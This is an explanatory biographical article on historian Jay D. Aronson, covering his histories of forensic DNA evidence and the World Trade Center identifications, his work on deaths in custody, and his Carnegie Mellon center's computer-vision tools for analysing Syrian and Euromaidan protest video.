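# Jay D. Aronson: from the history of DNA evidence to AI tools for human rights investigation

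## Aronson's career and the Center for Human Rights Science

Jay D. Aronson is a historian of science at Carnegie Mellon University in Pittsburgh, where he founded and directs the Center for Human Rights Science. He has written histories of forensic DNA testing and of the effort to identify the people who died at the World Trade Center. Since the mid-2010s he has also worked with computer scientists on software that helps human rights investigators search and compare video of protests and wars. He "primarily facilitates" this kind of partnership between computer scientists and human rights practitioners, according to his Carnegie Mellon faculty page, *Jay D. Aronson*.

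Aronson's academic field is science, technology and society (STS), the study of how scientific knowledge and technology shape institutions, law and politics, and are shaped by them. STS researchers tend to ask who controls a technique, who vouches for it and what happens when it reaches a courtroom. These questions apply to both DNA tests and AI software.

Aronson's practical reason for turning to AI was to help human rights groups analyze video. Human rights documentation means collecting, checking and preserving evidence of abuses for courts, inquiries, campaigns or the historical record. Much of that evidence is now user-generated video, which witnesses, participants or bystanders shoot and usually share on social media. The clips often lack metadata, the data stored with a file such as the time and place of recording, because social media platforms remove it. Investigators then have to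 work out where and when each clip was filmed, and a large protest can produce more footage than a small organization can watch. Machine learning, which builds software that finds patterns in example data and applies them to new data, can automate some of this work. The most relevant branch is computer vision, which analyzes images and video to find objects, scenes, movements or camera positions. When Stimmel described Aronson's plans in *Center for Human Rights Science Secures Over $1M for Video, Image Analysis* in December 2015, only military, corporate and intelligence staff had such tools, and Aronson wanted human rights groups to have them too.

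### From DNA evidence to casualty counts

Aronson received his doctorate in the history of science and technology from the University of Minnesota in 2004. He held fellowships at Harvard's Kennedy School of Government before and after the degree. Harvard Kennedy School's *Jay Aronson* dates the second, with the school's Program on Science, Technology and Society, to 2003–2004. He joined Carnegie Mellon's History Department in 2004. He was still an associate professor at the end of 2015 and is now Professor of Science, Technology, and Society.

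Aronson's dissertation on the rise of DNA profiling in American criminal justice became his first book, *Genetic Witness* (2007). Around the same time, he published on lawyers' use of brain imaging, then also a new science, in arguments over the death penalty for juveniles. He then spent nearly a decade studying the use of DNA to identify people missing after wars and disasters, with a team of anthropologists, bioethicists and forensic scientists he had assembled. The US National Institutes of Health and National Science Foundation funded the work. The resulting publications included a 2011 article on South Africa's search for people who had disappeared under apartheid. The largest was *Who Owns the Dead?* (2016), about the World Trade Center victims.

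With the political scientist Taylor Seybolt and the decision scientist Baruch Fischhoff, Aronson edited *Counting Civilian Casualties* (2013), which introduces two activities that people often confuse. Recording means listing individual deaths with whatever detail the sources allow. Estimation means using statistics to work out the total, including the deaths that nobody recorded. A family or a prosecutor can use a list of individual deaths, but it leaves out deaths in places that journalists and monitors could not reach.

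The simplest kind of estimate compares two lists. Suppose one group has recorded 100 deaths and another 80, and 40 names appear on both lists. The second group recorded 40 percent of the first group's deaths, so its 80 names are perhaps 40 percent of the real total, which would then be about 200. The formula is n₁ × n₂ / m, where m is the overlap. The two lists together hold only 140 names, so about 60 deaths would be missing from both. The estimate is reliable only if the two groups worked independently and every death had a similar chance of being recorded. Both assumptions can easily fail in a war, since every monitor records a bombing in a capital city but all of them miss a killing in a remote village.

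Aronson's own chapter in the book is "The Politics of Civilian Casualty Counts". The subject is typical of him, since both a government at war and its opponents have an interest in the count. The Center later worked with the Human Rights Data Analysis Group, a nonprofit organization of statisticians, on casualty reporting in Syria. In 2015 Aronson co-wrote an article in the *British Medical Journal* on the weapons that had killed Syrian civilians.

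### What the Center does

Aronson set up the Center for Human Rights Science in 2011. It offers technical help to human rights organizations through consultation, teaching and research, drawing on computer scientists and statisticians from across the university. Stimmel reported that its main areas in 2015 were human rights documentation and data analysis, the recording and estimation of civilian casualties, and DNA identification after conflict and disaster. These were essentially Aronson's earlier research interests with a video program added.

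In December 2015, the Center announced $1,185,000 for that program from the MacArthur Foundation, the Oak Foundation and Humanity United, to develop new ways of collecting, processing, archiving and analyzing large volumes of witness photographs and video. Aronson told Stimmel that colleagues around the campus had already given him a surprising amount of time and resources. He was worried about whether the collaboration would last, and the grants would let him pay graduate students and bring practitioners and scientists together. Carnegie Mellon University's *News & Events*, the Center's list of announcements, includes several other grants and gives amounts for two: $1.2 million from the National Institutes of Health to Aronson and the Carnegie Mellon ethicist Alex John London, for ethics and policy recommendations on DNA identification, and $100,000 from the Open Society Foundations in September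 2017.

The video work was guided by a steering committee with representatives from Amnesty International, the Carter Center, Human Rights Watch, the International Criminal Court, the Syria Justice and Accountability Center and SITU Research, a group that reconstructs events from visual evidence. Prospective users could therefore comment on the tools while engineers were still building them. The committee also included two Carnegie Mellon computer scientists, Yaser Sheikh of the Robotics Institute and Alex Hauptmann of the Language Technologies Institute. Hauptmann co-wrote a 2018 study with Aronson and others that used a large collection of eyewitness video to reconstruct the deaths of protesters in Ukraine.

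In September 2016 the Center announced new staff in statistics and in media analytics. Robin Mejia, a program manager, in 2018 organized a workshop on improving forensic science. Enrique Piracés, who worked on technology, took part in Electionland, a project of the newsroom ProPublica to monitor voting rights in the 2016 US election, and later spoke for the Center on responsible AI. By November 2019 investigators were using a Center tool called the Digital Evidence Vault to document airstrikes on civilians in Yemen. By then the Center had also endorsed the Toronto Declaration, a 2018 statement on equality and non-discrimination in machine learning.

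In May 2020 the Center joined the Partnership on AI, a coalition of companies, universities and civil society groups. In June its researchers contributed video analysis to a *Washington Post* story on anti-Black discrimination in China. The list of announcements ends on December 10, 2020, with Piracés's appearance at a forum of the American Association for the Advancement of Science.

The Center has stayed open. *Deaths in Custody*, the University of Texas at Austin's speaker list for a November 2024 conference, names Aronson as the Center's director. So does *Research Institutes, Centers & Initiatives*, the 2026 directory of Carnegie Mellon University's humanities and social sciences college, which describes the Center's purpose as getting the latest data tools to the human rights community. The Center has probably shrunk, though an undated Carnegie Mellon staff list with one business manager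 and seven past research assistants is weak evidence of that. It has probably also followed Aronson to a new subject, deaths in custody, which has been the focus of most of his own publishing and speaking since 2020.

Aronson's link to Carnegie Mellon's Block Center for Technology and Society, which supports projects on AI, robotics and the future of work, is unconfirmed. Carnegie Mellon University's *Our People* does not list him among the center's director, staff and advisors. The center also has 115 affiliates, experts at Carnegie Mellon and partner universities, according to the same page. Affiliation seems to be a loose connection, because anyone interested writes to a member of staff and the center states no duties for affiliates. Aronson does appear in Carnegie Mellon University's *Faculty* list for a separate body, the Center for Ethics and Policy.

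### Deaths in custody

Aronson met Roger A. Mitchell Jr., a forensic pathologist who has served as chief medical examiner of Washington, DC, at a conference in Toronto in 2017. They told Blackwell, in *Unlocking the Black Box of In-Custody Deaths*, that they talked about custody data at the hotel bar for more than two hours and that Mitchell proposed a book. Aronson, who had not planned to write about the subject and had only just met Mitchell, was skeptical. By October 2019, though, a student at the Center was working through prison data. An older version of Carnegie Mellon University's *Jay D. Aronson* also describes a project with Mitchell and the Pennsylvania Prison Society on deaths in custody and at the hands of police.

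In *Death in Custody* (2023), Mitchell and Aronson argue that the United States does not know how many people die between first contact with police and release from jail or prison, and that officials have deliberately kept it that way. Their largely historical evidence runs from Ida B. Wells, the journalist who counted lynchings in the late nineteenth century, to the *Washington Post*'s database of police shootings. They argue that independent counts have always been more reliable than official ones, and add that the same government can count deaths from tobacco, childbirth and accidents at work.

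Their main proposal is a checkbox on the US Standard Certificate of Death. Whoever certifies a death would mark if it happened in custody, and that information would go to the state and then to the National Center for Health Statistics, the federal agency that compiles the country's death records. The count would no longer depend on jails and police departments reporting on themselves. In the book, they also call for national standards of investigation and independent regional and federal review panels. According to AZ Luminaria's *Treating deaths in custody as public health issue could lead to solutions* (2023), they cite existing checkboxes as a precedent, such as the one for transport deaths, which gave researchers data that helped bring about measures like seatbelt laws.

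In an extract from the book, Mitchell and Aronson predict that registrars will complain of extra work, that police will fear blame for heart attacks and overdoses they could not have prevented, and that others will point to the existing reporting systems. They reply to the last objection that those systems have not produced a number. A harder difficulty is that a checkbox gives the reporting to coroners and medical examiners, whom Mitchell and Aronson often find complicit in the silence. This is presumably why they pair the checkbox with reform of death investigation.

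*Data on Deaths and Deaths in Custody* (2025), a chapter from the National Academies, which advise the US government on science, supports the book's claim that data on these deaths are lacking but complicates its claim that the ignorance is deliberate. Until 2019 the Bureau of Justice Statistics collected deaths from state prisons and local jails, with average response rates of 100 and 98 percent. It published totals, including 3,853 deaths in state prisons and 1,200 in jails for 2019, so Mitchell and Aronson's statement that these data were never publicly available can be true only of the underlying records. The Justice Department then moved the task to a grant-making agency that had no infrastructure for it. The new agency's 2020 figures included about half as many jail deaths as the bureau had counted the year before. For fiscal 2021 the Government Accountability Office, Congress's auditor,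 found nearly 1,000 deaths that states had potentially failed to report, and 70 percent of the records received lacked at least one required item. Much of this looks like ordinary administrative failure. But the law lets the department cut a state's grant by up to 10 percent for not reporting, and as of 2023 it had never done so, which fits better with the book's view that the ignorance is deliberate.

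Deaths during arrest were always the weakest part of the official count. The Bureau of Justice Statistics found that its program for counting them had caught only about half. It then searched public sources with the help of machine learning and asked police and medical examiners to confirm the results. For June to August 2015, the search identified 386 possible arrest-related deaths. Police agencies confirmed 296 and reported 48 more. This is good evidence for the book's claim that outside counts can be better than self-reporting, though the 48 additional deaths show that outside counts also miss people.

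The checkbox gained its most important endorsement so far in 2025. The National Academies report *Strengthening the U.S. Medicolegal Death Investigation System* recommends that Congress have the National Center for Health Statistics add it to the standard certificate. The report also recommends yearly mortality reviews by state or local health departments and returning data collection to the Bureau of Justice Statistics. National Academies records list Mitchell as a member of the committee, so the endorsement is not wholly independent. But this was a consensus report, and the other members included two federal judges, one of whom co-chaired the committee.

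The recommendation is not binding, and a checkbox would show only whether a death happened in custody, not why the person died. In ICPA's *Deaths in Custody* (2026), a review published in August by an international network of prison oversight specialists, Lillian McLemore and Andrea Armstrong still describe official reporting as often inconsistent and inaccurate. They cite an analysis in which 40 percent of US custody deaths between October 2019 and September 2023 were labeled "undetermined". Some of those cases may still have been open, since "unavailable pending an investigation" was the most common entry for jail deaths in the federal data for 2020–2023.

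## Two histories of DNA identification: American courts and Ground Zero

Before he turned to deaths in custody, Aronson wrote two books about DNA profiling, which compares stretches of DNA that vary between people to judge whether two samples come from the same person or from relatives. *Genetic Witness* (2007) covers the technique's first decade in American criminal courts. *Who Owns the Dead?* (2016) is about New York's attempt to use it to identify everyone who died at the World Trade Center.

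### How an early match was made

American courts first heard DNA evidence in 1987. The test examined places in the genome where a short sequence repeats back to back, with the number of repeats varying greatly from person to person. Alec Jeffreys, a geneticist at the University of Leicester, had found these variable number tandem repeats (VNTRs) by accident in 1984. They have no medical significance, but more repeats make a longer stretch of DNA, and a laboratory can measure that length.

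An analyst took DNA from, say, a bloodstain and cut it up with a bacterial enzyme that always cuts at the same short sequence. The analyst then put the fragments into one end of a slab of gel and applied an electric field, which pulled the negatively charged DNA through the gel. Short fragments traveled farther than long ones. A radioactive probe that binds to the repeats then left dark bands on X-ray film. Geneticists call such a place in the genome a marker. At each marker, a person has one band if the copies from the two parents look the same length, and two if they look different. The analyst ran the suspect's DNA alongside the DNA from the stain and checked whether the bands lined up.

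The law professor David Kaye (2007) explains in *The Science of DNA Identification* that VNTR lengths are almost continuous, so two bands can sit very close together and still come from different people. A laboratory therefore needs to decide in advance how close two bands must be to count as a match.

A match also means little if half the population would match. Analysts therefore calculated a random-match probability, the chance that an unrelated person picked at random would have the same profile. They estimated how common the suspect's bands were at each marker and multiplied the frequencies: P = p₁ × p₂ × … × pₙ for n markers.

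As an invented example, suppose a DNA profile has four independent markers, each shared by 1 person in 20. The chance that a random person has all four is (1/20)⁴, or 1 in 160,000. But if 1 person in 10 shares each marker in the group the culprit comes from, the chance in that group is (1/10)⁴, or 1 in 10,000. A twofold error at each marker produces a sixteenfold error in the result. If the group has 800,000 people, a jury given the first figure would expect about 5 of them to have the profile, when the true number is about 80.

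Neither figure is the probability that the defendant is innocent, and neither includes the risk of laboratory error. If sample mix-ups cause a laboratory to report a false match once in 1,000 tests, that risk is 160 times as large as a 1 in 160,000 risk of a coincidental match.

### Ten years of dispute

Private companies did much of the early testing, and defense lawyers were slow to challenge it. When a Florida appeals court approved DNA evidence in 1988, no defense expert had testified at the trial. In a Texas case that Kaye describes, three professors testified for the prosecution. The defense's expert was certified to teach science in public schools and thought radioactivity was too new for scientists to have accepted it. Other courts then cited rulings like this as proof that scientists accepted the method.

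The first serious challenge came in *People v. Castro*, a New York murder case decided in 1989. Lifecodes, a commercial laboratory, had reported that blood on a watch matched the victim's. The defense lawyer Barry Scheck told Gitschier, in *The Innocence Project at Twenty*, that the laboratory had no rule for declaring a match and had matched bands six standard deviations apart. Measurement error alone would almost never separate two readings of the same fragment by that much.

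Scheck is hardly neutral, but the prosecution's own scientists came to a similar view. Richard Roberts, a prosecution witness who later won a Nobel Prize, proposed that the experts on both sides meet without the lawyers. The experts agreed in a joint statement that the data could not reliably show either a match or a mismatch. After a twelve-week hearing, the judge excluded the match.

The ruling was narrower than its fame suggests. According to *Admissibility of DNA Evidence* (1991), a law review article, the judge accepted the theory behind DNA identification and said that the tests could be reliable. The article counted only two courts that had excluded such evidence. Most judges let jurors weigh sloppy testing instead of excluding the results because of it.

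The argument over population genetics did more damage. The standard calculation treated each race as one large population whose members mate at random. Critics, including the geneticist Richard Lewontin, objected that people tend to have children within their own ethnic or religious group, so a profile could be far more common in one group than in the race as a whole. Lewontin's best-known finding, from 1972, was that 85.4 percent of human genetic diversity lies within populations, a figure that *Forensic genetics through the lens of Lewontin* takes as its starting point. That finding is compatible with the objection, because a small average difference between groups does not guarantee a small difference at four particular markers, and multiplying the marker frequencies compounds any difference. Several state supreme courts decided that the calculation failed their legal test, which was general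 acceptance among scientists.

In 1992 a committee of the National Academies proposed a compromise, the "ceiling principle". For each marker, analysts would use the highest frequency found among a range of sampled populations, with a minimum of 5 percent. In the illustration above, they would put 1 in 10 into the formula even if the figure for most groups were 1 in 20. Eric Lander, a committee member and MIT biologist who had testified for the defense in *Castro*, invented the rule. Many population geneticists thought it arbitrary and far too cautious. It also backfired in court, because the need for a compromise suggested that scientists did not accept the original method. *The New York Times* reported on its front page that the committee wanted judges to stop admitting DNA evidence, and corrected the story a day later.

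Meanwhile, the FBI was standardizing the field. It opened its own DNA laboratory in 1988 and convened a working group of crime laboratories to agree on common procedures, which they needed to compare profiles or share a database. In 1994 Congress gave the bureau, which itself produced DNA evidence for prosecutors, the task of issuing national quality standards.

The dispute was settled the same year, when Lander and the FBI geneticist Bruce Budowle published "DNA Fingerprinting Dispute Laid to Rest" in *Nature*. The commentary pointed to better laboratory standards and new research on subpopulations. In 1996 a second National Academies committee, on which Kaye served, concluded from data collected around the world that the usual calculation was generally sound. That year the Illinois Supreme Court cited the commentary as proof that the concerns had not held up, and in 1997 it decided that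 trial courts no longer needed a hearing on the question.

Aronson puts the end of the debate even earlier, writing that it was "essentially over" when O.J. Simpson's murder trial began in January 1995, as Caudill notes in a review of *Genetic Witness*. If so, scientists and courts treated the matter as closed before the second committee reported.

### Why reliability took so long

Aronson argues that DNA profiling became reliable slowly. At first, laboratories had no robust quality control, analysts interpreted results more by assumption than by evidence, and errors could enter at every stage. Most of these faults came to light only because defense lawyers challenged a technology that prosecutors called infallible. These disputes were wasteful and often personal, but in Aronson's account they greatly improved the evidence. He based his account on court opinions and interviews with lawyers,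 geneticists and forensic scientists. Caudill describes the approach as "co-production", meaning that business competition, politics and the needs of the courts shaped the science of DNA profiling along with laboratory work.

The case is strongest for laboratory practice, where *Castro* exposed faults that earlier trials had missed and that both sides' experts acknowledged. It is weaker for the statistics, since the 1996 committee largely vindicated the calculation that the critics had attacked. A skeptic could say that this part of the dispute took several years and changed little. Aronson's best reply would be that nobody had the data before the dispute to know that the calculation was sound.

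In *American Scientist* (2011), the criminologist Simon Cole compared *Genetic Witness* with Kaye's later book on the same disputes. He found Aronson's book more readable and better at giving context, but less detailed on the law and the technology. Cole had also endorsed *Genetic Witness* for its publisher, so his praise carries slightly less weight than his criticism. But his main complaint about Kaye supports Aronson. Kaye often faults the defense lawyers and mentions only once how little money most of them have. If finding errors depends on the defense, errors will be missed when the defense lacks money.

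By the time the dispute ended, laboratories were abandoning the disputed method for the polymerase chain reaction (PCR), which copies a small piece of DNA, then copies the copies, until there may be a million times as much. Analysts then measure short tandem repeats (STRs), in which a unit of only a few base pairs, the "letters" of DNA, repeats a fairly small number of times. Each STR varies less than a VNTR but is much easier to read. Fluorescent labels replaced radioactive ones, and Jeffreys's original technique is now obsolete in forensic work, according to *DNA fingerprinting in forensics*.

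The new methods brought new problems. Cole noted in 2011 that experts still disagreed about how to interpret samples that mix several people's DNA, and that courts had paid less attention to this than to population genetics. He also retold the case of the "phantom of Heilbronn", a supposed serial killer whose DNA kept turning up at German crime scenes. Officials spent $18 million and 16,000 hours of overtime on the search. The DNA belonged to a woman who packed the swabs investigators used to collect samples. The profile was accurate, but the swabs were contaminated, which fits Aronson's view that a perfect identification technology remains a dream.

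### The promise at Ground Zero

On September 11, 2001, Aronson was in London researching the dissertation that became *Genetic Witness*. He told Foreword Reviews in *Is There a Right Way to Remember 9/11?* that he had just met a defense lawyer involved in challenges to DNA profiling in England. He later planned to write two articles about the World Trade Center as one of many case studies in his research on the missing. He expected a success story that other countries could copy, which "turned out to be a terrible assumption".

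After the attacks, Charles Hirsch, New York's chief medical examiner, promised that his staff would try to identify every body part larger than a thumbnail and return it to the family, not only establish who had died. After the Oklahoma City bombing of 1995, officials had labeled the unidentified remains "common tissue" and buried them together, according to *How we respond to mass death* in Maclean's. DNA identification had improved so much in six years that a far more ambitious promise seemed possible. Aronson also sees cultural and political motives. The city needed to recover the remains, honor the dead and redevelop the site, according to *Who Owns the Dead?* (2016), Carnegie Mellon University's announcement of his book. In *The Enduring Political Power of 9/11 Victims* (2016), a *Washington Post* op-ed, Aronson writes that the effort was also a signal that Americans valued human life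 and the terrorists did not.

Searchers recovered whole bodies for only 293 of the 2,753 people who died. They found about 21,900 pieces of the others, many of them slivers of bone. That is an average of about nine for each of these victims, so a newly identified fragment often belongs to someone the office has already named.

Fires burned in the debris for about three months, and firefighters soaked it with water. This made identification even harder, because heat, moisture and bacteria all break DNA into shorter pieces. A test can read a marker only if some copies of that stretch of DNA remain unbroken. STRs are short, so they are more likely than longer markers to survive intact, but a badly damaged bone may still yield results for only a few markers or none.

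The examiners compared the DNA they could read from the remains with DNA from the victims' belongings or relatives. A child shares at least one version of each marker with each parent, so a family's samples can show whether a fragment probably came from their missing relative. Statistical methods extended these comparisons to partial profiles. Aronson writes that many of these techniques came from investigations of mass killing in Argentina, Bosnia and elsewhere, rather than from criminal justice.

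Random matches are a bigger problem here than in a trial. If a fragment gives four markers with a match probability of 1 in 10,000, as in the earlier illustration, comparing it with 2,753 victims would produce a false match about a quarter of the time. Even at 1 in 160,000, comparing all 21,900 fragments with all the victims would produce several hundred false matches. A partial profile that might impress a jury in a case with one suspect is therefore not enough to identify a fragment.

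By September 2016, 15 years after the attacks, the NYC Office of Chief Medical Examiner had identified 1,640 victims. It was the most expensive forensic investigation in US history, costing more than $80 million, or at least $48,000 for each person identified. The office has since tested all 21,905 remains, Michigan Public (2025) reported, and it retests those that yielded no DNA whenever the methods improve. In 2021 the office renewed its promise to the families to do "whatever it takes for as long as it takes".

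The newest method is forensic investigative genetic genealogy. Investigators search genealogical databases for distant relatives and build family trees until they reach a likely name, which the medical examiner then has to confirm by DNA or other means. The first identification made this way brought the total to 1,654 and left 1,099 victims unidentified, according to the NYC Mayor's Office's *Mayor Mamdani and Office of Chief Medical Examiner Announce New Identification* (2026), published on August 24. By October 15 a second had raised the total to 1,655, according to FireRescue1's *New forensic DNA technique identifies second victim of 9/11 attacks* (2026). The total has risen by 15 in ten years, and about 40 percent of those who died remain unidentified.

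### The families and the memorial

The promise also ruled out burying unidentified remains in a common grave, the usual solution after earlier wars and disasters. Because each fragment might one day be identified, each has its own place in a repository at the World Trade Center site, and the medical examiner's office has committed to retesting them in perpetuity.

Families had already clashed with the city over the debris, which workers sifted at Fresh Kills, a landfill on Staten Island. Many were appalled that their relatives' remains had gone to a garbage dump. The dispute over the memorial lasted longer. A vocal group of families wanted the unidentified remains kept above ground, apart from the museum, in a place anyone could visit for free. Forensic scientists needed continued access to the remains, and the repository ended up inside the main structure, about 20 meters down in the bedrock.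 Some relatives felt this made the dead look like museum exhibits.

Aronson wanted to explain why behavior that "sometimes seemed like irrational" emotion made sense to the families. He found he could not understand the objectors without going back to the start of the recovery, so two planned articles became a book. He did not conclude that the objectors were right about the memorial and museum. He told Foreword Reviews that both achieve their goals "in a dignified and respectful manner" and that his biggest complaints were the price of entry and the airport-like security.

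His sharper criticism is that George W. Bush and members of his administration used the victims to justify the wars in Afghanistan and Iraq. Many relatives, including several he interviewed, were deeply uncomfortable with this. Those wars left mass graves of their own. Aronson asks whether anyone will make the same unending scientific effort to identify the people in them, and thinks the answer may well be no.

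Reviewers mostly praised his fairness. In her *Science* review, *Remembering 9/11*, the forensic scientist Sue Black (2016) called the book a "nonjudgmental chronicle" of the conflict and wrote that Aronson showed no favoritism. That description fits his treatment of the memorial better than his treatment of the wars. Aronson said that he had come to empathize with the objecting families and found it nearly impossible to experience the museum objectively. Carnegie Mellon's announcement also quotes warm praise from the historian Thomas Laqueur, but Aronson names Laqueur among the scholars who most influenced him, so his praise is weaker evidence.

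### From DNA to human rights work

Before he worked on human rights, Aronson studied how DNA was changing the right of convicted people to challenge their convictions. He told Foreword Reviews that it was "a logical next step" to look at other rights and other countries, which led to his research on the missing.

Aronson also studied South Africa, where the Truth and Reconciliation Commission closed with many people still missing from the apartheid years. A Missing Persons Task Team in the national prosecuting authority took up the search. The team uses the commission's evidence and its own inquiries to find likely graves, and the University of the Western Cape set up DNA testing to supplement that work, according to *Molecular genetic identification of skeletal remains of apartheid activists in South Africa*. The team modeled itself on the Argentine Forensic Anthropology Team, which works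 closely with relatives. By April 2018 the South African team had recovered the remains of 138 people, according to South African History Online's page on the Task Team. New York's examiners had to match fragments they already held to a list of names, whereas the South African team first had to find the bodies. Aronson's 2011 article assesses the strengths and limitations of this search. He has said more generally that a lack of money and political will makes identification harder outside the United States.

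Aronson does not mention video or AI in the Foreword Reviews interview or the *Washington Post* op-ed, so any link from DNA to his later software work is an inference, though a reasonable one. He had seen human rights investigators help develop DNA identification and had asked who would benefit from it. His stated aim for video analysis was likewise to give human rights groups tools that only governments and companies had. But the book on Ground Zero cannot simply have led to the software. He first took the idea for the book to Harvard University Press in the summer of 2013, two years after he set up the Center for Human Rights Science, and the Center announced its video grants nine months before the book came out.

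## How the Center's software searched and aligned conflict video

The Center's video tools date from the 2010s, before general-purpose AI models could search footage from a written description. Computer scientists at Carnegie Mellon built the tools, while Aronson arranged the work and explained it to investigators.

Aronson set out an early version of the idea in *Crowd-Training Machine Learning Systems for Human Rights Abuse Documentation*, a 2014 workshop talk. In three years of war, people had uploaded more than 650,000 videos from Syria. Software could not sort them without a lot of training, because landmarks and weapons differ from one conflict to the next. Aronson proposed that volunteers with relevant knowledge help train the software as events unfolded, instead of sorting the videos themselves as volunteers do in many crowdsourcing projects. Monitoring could then continue after the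 public had lost interest. In the tests that followed, though, Carnegie Mellon researchers chose the training examples themselves.

### Searching Syrian video

Aronson's *Computer Vision and Machine Learning for Human Rights Video Analysis* (2018) describes the search system, E-LAMP (Event Labeling through Analytic Media Processing). The software split each video into scenes and took a still image from the middle of each scene. It then extracted features from the footage, such as shapes, movement, sounds, on-screen text and speech in English or Arabic.

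To find tanks, for example, an operator gave E-LAMP some clips with tanks and some without. E-LAMP used the differences to train a classifier, a model that scores how likely an item is to belong to a category. It then scored the whole collection and listed the most likely matches first. The operator marked each match right or wrong, E-LAMP adjusted the model, and the process repeated until most of the results were correct. Processing 800 hours of video cost about $1,872 in computing, or $2.34 per hour of video.

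The researchers first tried this on about 500 videos from Aleppo in late 2013, looking for weapons. E-LAMP came with more than 2,500 ready-made categories, but none for mortar launchers. Its "weapon" and "machine gun" categories probably came from videos of hunting, gun collecting and recreational shooting. The researchers therefore had to find a few mortar launchers themselves before the software could search for more. Because the first model recognized mortar launchers by their outline, it also picked out power lines, truck-mounted anti-aircraft guns and other long, straight objects against similar backgrounds.

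The videos in this collection were good evidence that a weapon had reached a region. Even a perfect search could not have shown how common the weapons were, because rebel groups filmed their arsenals for publicity and avoided showing their defeats.

A larger test searched 13,570 YouTube videos for corpses and for helicopters, which the Syrian government used to drop barrel bombs. The errors in the helicopter search were mostly airplanes. Near the bottom of its top 100 results were a pirate flag, whose crossed bones resembled rotors, and an insurance company's gecko falling with its legs spread. In the corpse search, 95 of the top 100 results were correct on the first attempt. The errors included an open artichoke flower and pink blossoms against dark leaves, which had roughly the shape and contrast of a dead person's face.

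The figure of 95 percent measures precision, the share of results that are correct. It does not measure recall, the share of all the real cases that the search found. If the collection had 120 scenes with corpses, the 95 correct results in the top 100 would be 79 percent of them. If it had 2,000, they would be less than 5 percent. To measure recall, someone would have to watch the whole collection, or at least a random sample of it.

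Aronson thought the search had probably missed many cases. The researchers had defined a corpse as a bloodied, motionless, horizontal body with a visible face, so finding bodies without blood or with covered faces would require a separate classifier. An operator could catch more cases by accepting lower-scoring results, but would then have more false matches to discard. The search could lead an investigator to evidence of a killing, but it could not show that no other killings were on film. Like a list of recorded casualties, the number of results was not a death toll.

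Aronson thought E-LAMP worked best as a filter that removed irrelevant footage and pointed analysts to the right part of a video. He did not consider it reliable enough to label a collection without a lot of human checking.

### Aligning the Euromaidan footage

Pavel Dykan and Alexandra Yatsenko, lawyers for families of people killed in the Euromaidan protests in Kyiv, needed not only to find shootings on video but also to establish when and where the footage was filmed. Their partnership with the Center dates to a conference in the summer of 2015, according to Carnegie Mellon University's *Event Reconstruction for Euromaidan*.

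On February 20, 2014, gunfire in central Kyiv killed 48 protesters and four members of the security forces. Prosecutors charged officers of the Berkut, a riot police unit, with murder. The police responded that protesters and snipers, some of them in the Hotel Ukrayina, had been shooting at them. The lawyers needed to know where the fatal shots had come from and whether those killed had been a threat to anyone.

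The collection held 520 videos of that morning, about 65 hours of footage. Almost all of them came from the internet and lacked metadata. An analyst who knew the area well had already spent eight months aligning videos by eye and ear. Aronson, Cole and colleagues (2018) write in *Reconstructing Human Rights Violations Using Large Eyewitness Video Collections* that this was hard because smoke hung over the street, many people wore similar clothes, and the cameras were far apart and pointed at different things. The analyst produced a three-by-three grid of videos that lasted 4 hours, 37 minutes and 19 seconds and had large gaps.

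Three Carnegie Mellon researchers, Junwei Liang, Desai Fan and Po-Yao Huang, developed software to speed this up. Many of the videos were edited compilations, so a program first detected abrupt scene changes and cut the footage there. It discarded clips shorter than seven seconds to save computing time. That left 4,537 clips totaling 52 hours and 24 minutes. Comparing every clip with every other one would involve about 10.3 million pairs, far too many for a person to check.

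The software compared the clips by sound, because two people filming from opposite ends of a street will both record the same explosion even if their pictures have nothing in common. The program labeled the sounds in each clip using a fixed list that included gunshots, screams, wind, music and amplified speeches, then looked for clips with similar sounds in a similar order. Matches could not be exact, because microphones differ and a nearby shot sounds different from a distant one. iRevolutions' *Using Sound and Artificial Intelligence to Detect Human Rights Violations* quotes the 2016 technical report in which the team warned that the results were noisy and would probably include mistakes. A person therefore checked each likely match.

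The person checking the alignment also had to correct for the speed of sound, about 340 meters per second. A camera 170 meters farther from an explosion records the bang half a second later. If the software lines up the videos by the bang, the pictures are half a second out of step, so the checker had to shift one of the videos.

| | Length of video | Share of the 52h24m |
|---|---|---|
| Aligned by hand | 4h37m19s | 9% |
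| Aligned with the software | 4h16m13s | 8% |
| Aligned both ways | 2h01m22s | 4% |
| Combined total | 6h52m10s | 13% |
| Duplicates of other footage | 10h40m02s | 20% |

The software raised the total amount of aligned video by about 49 percent, but nearly half of what it aligned was video the analyst had already aligned. About 87 percent of the footage remained unaligned. Duplicates explain only part of this, since excluding them would raise the aligned share to 16 percent at most.

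Aronson reports that the software's work took a few days, compared with the analyst's eight months. Those few days don't include development, and the Center and its partner SITU Research spent the first nine months of the project developing their systems. The software therefore probably saved no time on this case alone, but it would save time when someone used it again.

The system was less successful at working out where each camera had stood. The team collected photographs of the area with known locations from Google Street View and the photo-sharing site Flickr. Software compared them with stills from the videos and suggested the most likely location to a person, who accepted it or moved on to the next. This placed about 12 percent of the videos. Another 10 percent had been shot indoors, and 11 percent had no usable landmarks. The system failed to place the remaining 66 percent or so.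 Excluding the indoor videos and those without usable landmarks, it placed only about one in seven.

SITU Research turned the results into an interactive program for use in court. A map and a timeline showed how police and protesters moved between 8:00 and 12:30 that morning. Viewers could also pick videos from an archive by time or place and play them side by side. The most detailed analysis covered three deaths and, according to SITU Research's *Euromaidan Event Reconstruction* (2018), combined the videos with autopsy reports and a three-dimensional survey of the site.

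In a footnote, Aronson and his co-authors acknowledge that they did not check that every video was authentic, and say they would have done so in an independent investigation. This was a real weakness for a court, though many overlapping recordings of the same events are much harder to fake than one.

### What happened at the trial

The lawyers presented the reconstruction in Ukraine in June 2018. In Ukraine Crisis Media Center's *3D reconstruction of the Maidan shootings of February 20, 2014*, Yatsenko says the reconstruction proved that the three fatal shots had definitely come from the police sector. Aronson and colleagues had more cautiously described only the most likely places where the shots came from. Yatsenko added that the court had received the data on a drive and passed it to the defense, and that the lawyers would formally ask to add it to the case file.

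Irish Examiner's *Who killed the Kiev protesters?* went further, describing the reconstruction as "received as evidence", but the verdict contradicts this. *Maidan Massacre Trial Verdict Selected Excerpts Confirming False-Flag Massacre* (2023) is a partisan selection in machine translation, but the court's wording on this point is fairly clear. Between April 26 and July 17, 2018, the court held five sessions, with the defendants and their lawyers taking part, to disclose a computer program that visualized what had happened to three people. The victims' representative, who had asked for the procedure, then never put the program forward for the court to examine. The judges cited this as an example of how the parties had slowed the trial.

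The court therefore neither accepted nor rejected the reconstruction, and it is unclear why the lawyers dropped it. Aronson and his co-authors had wondered how the defense might challenge it and how persuasive it would be, but the trial did not resolve either question.

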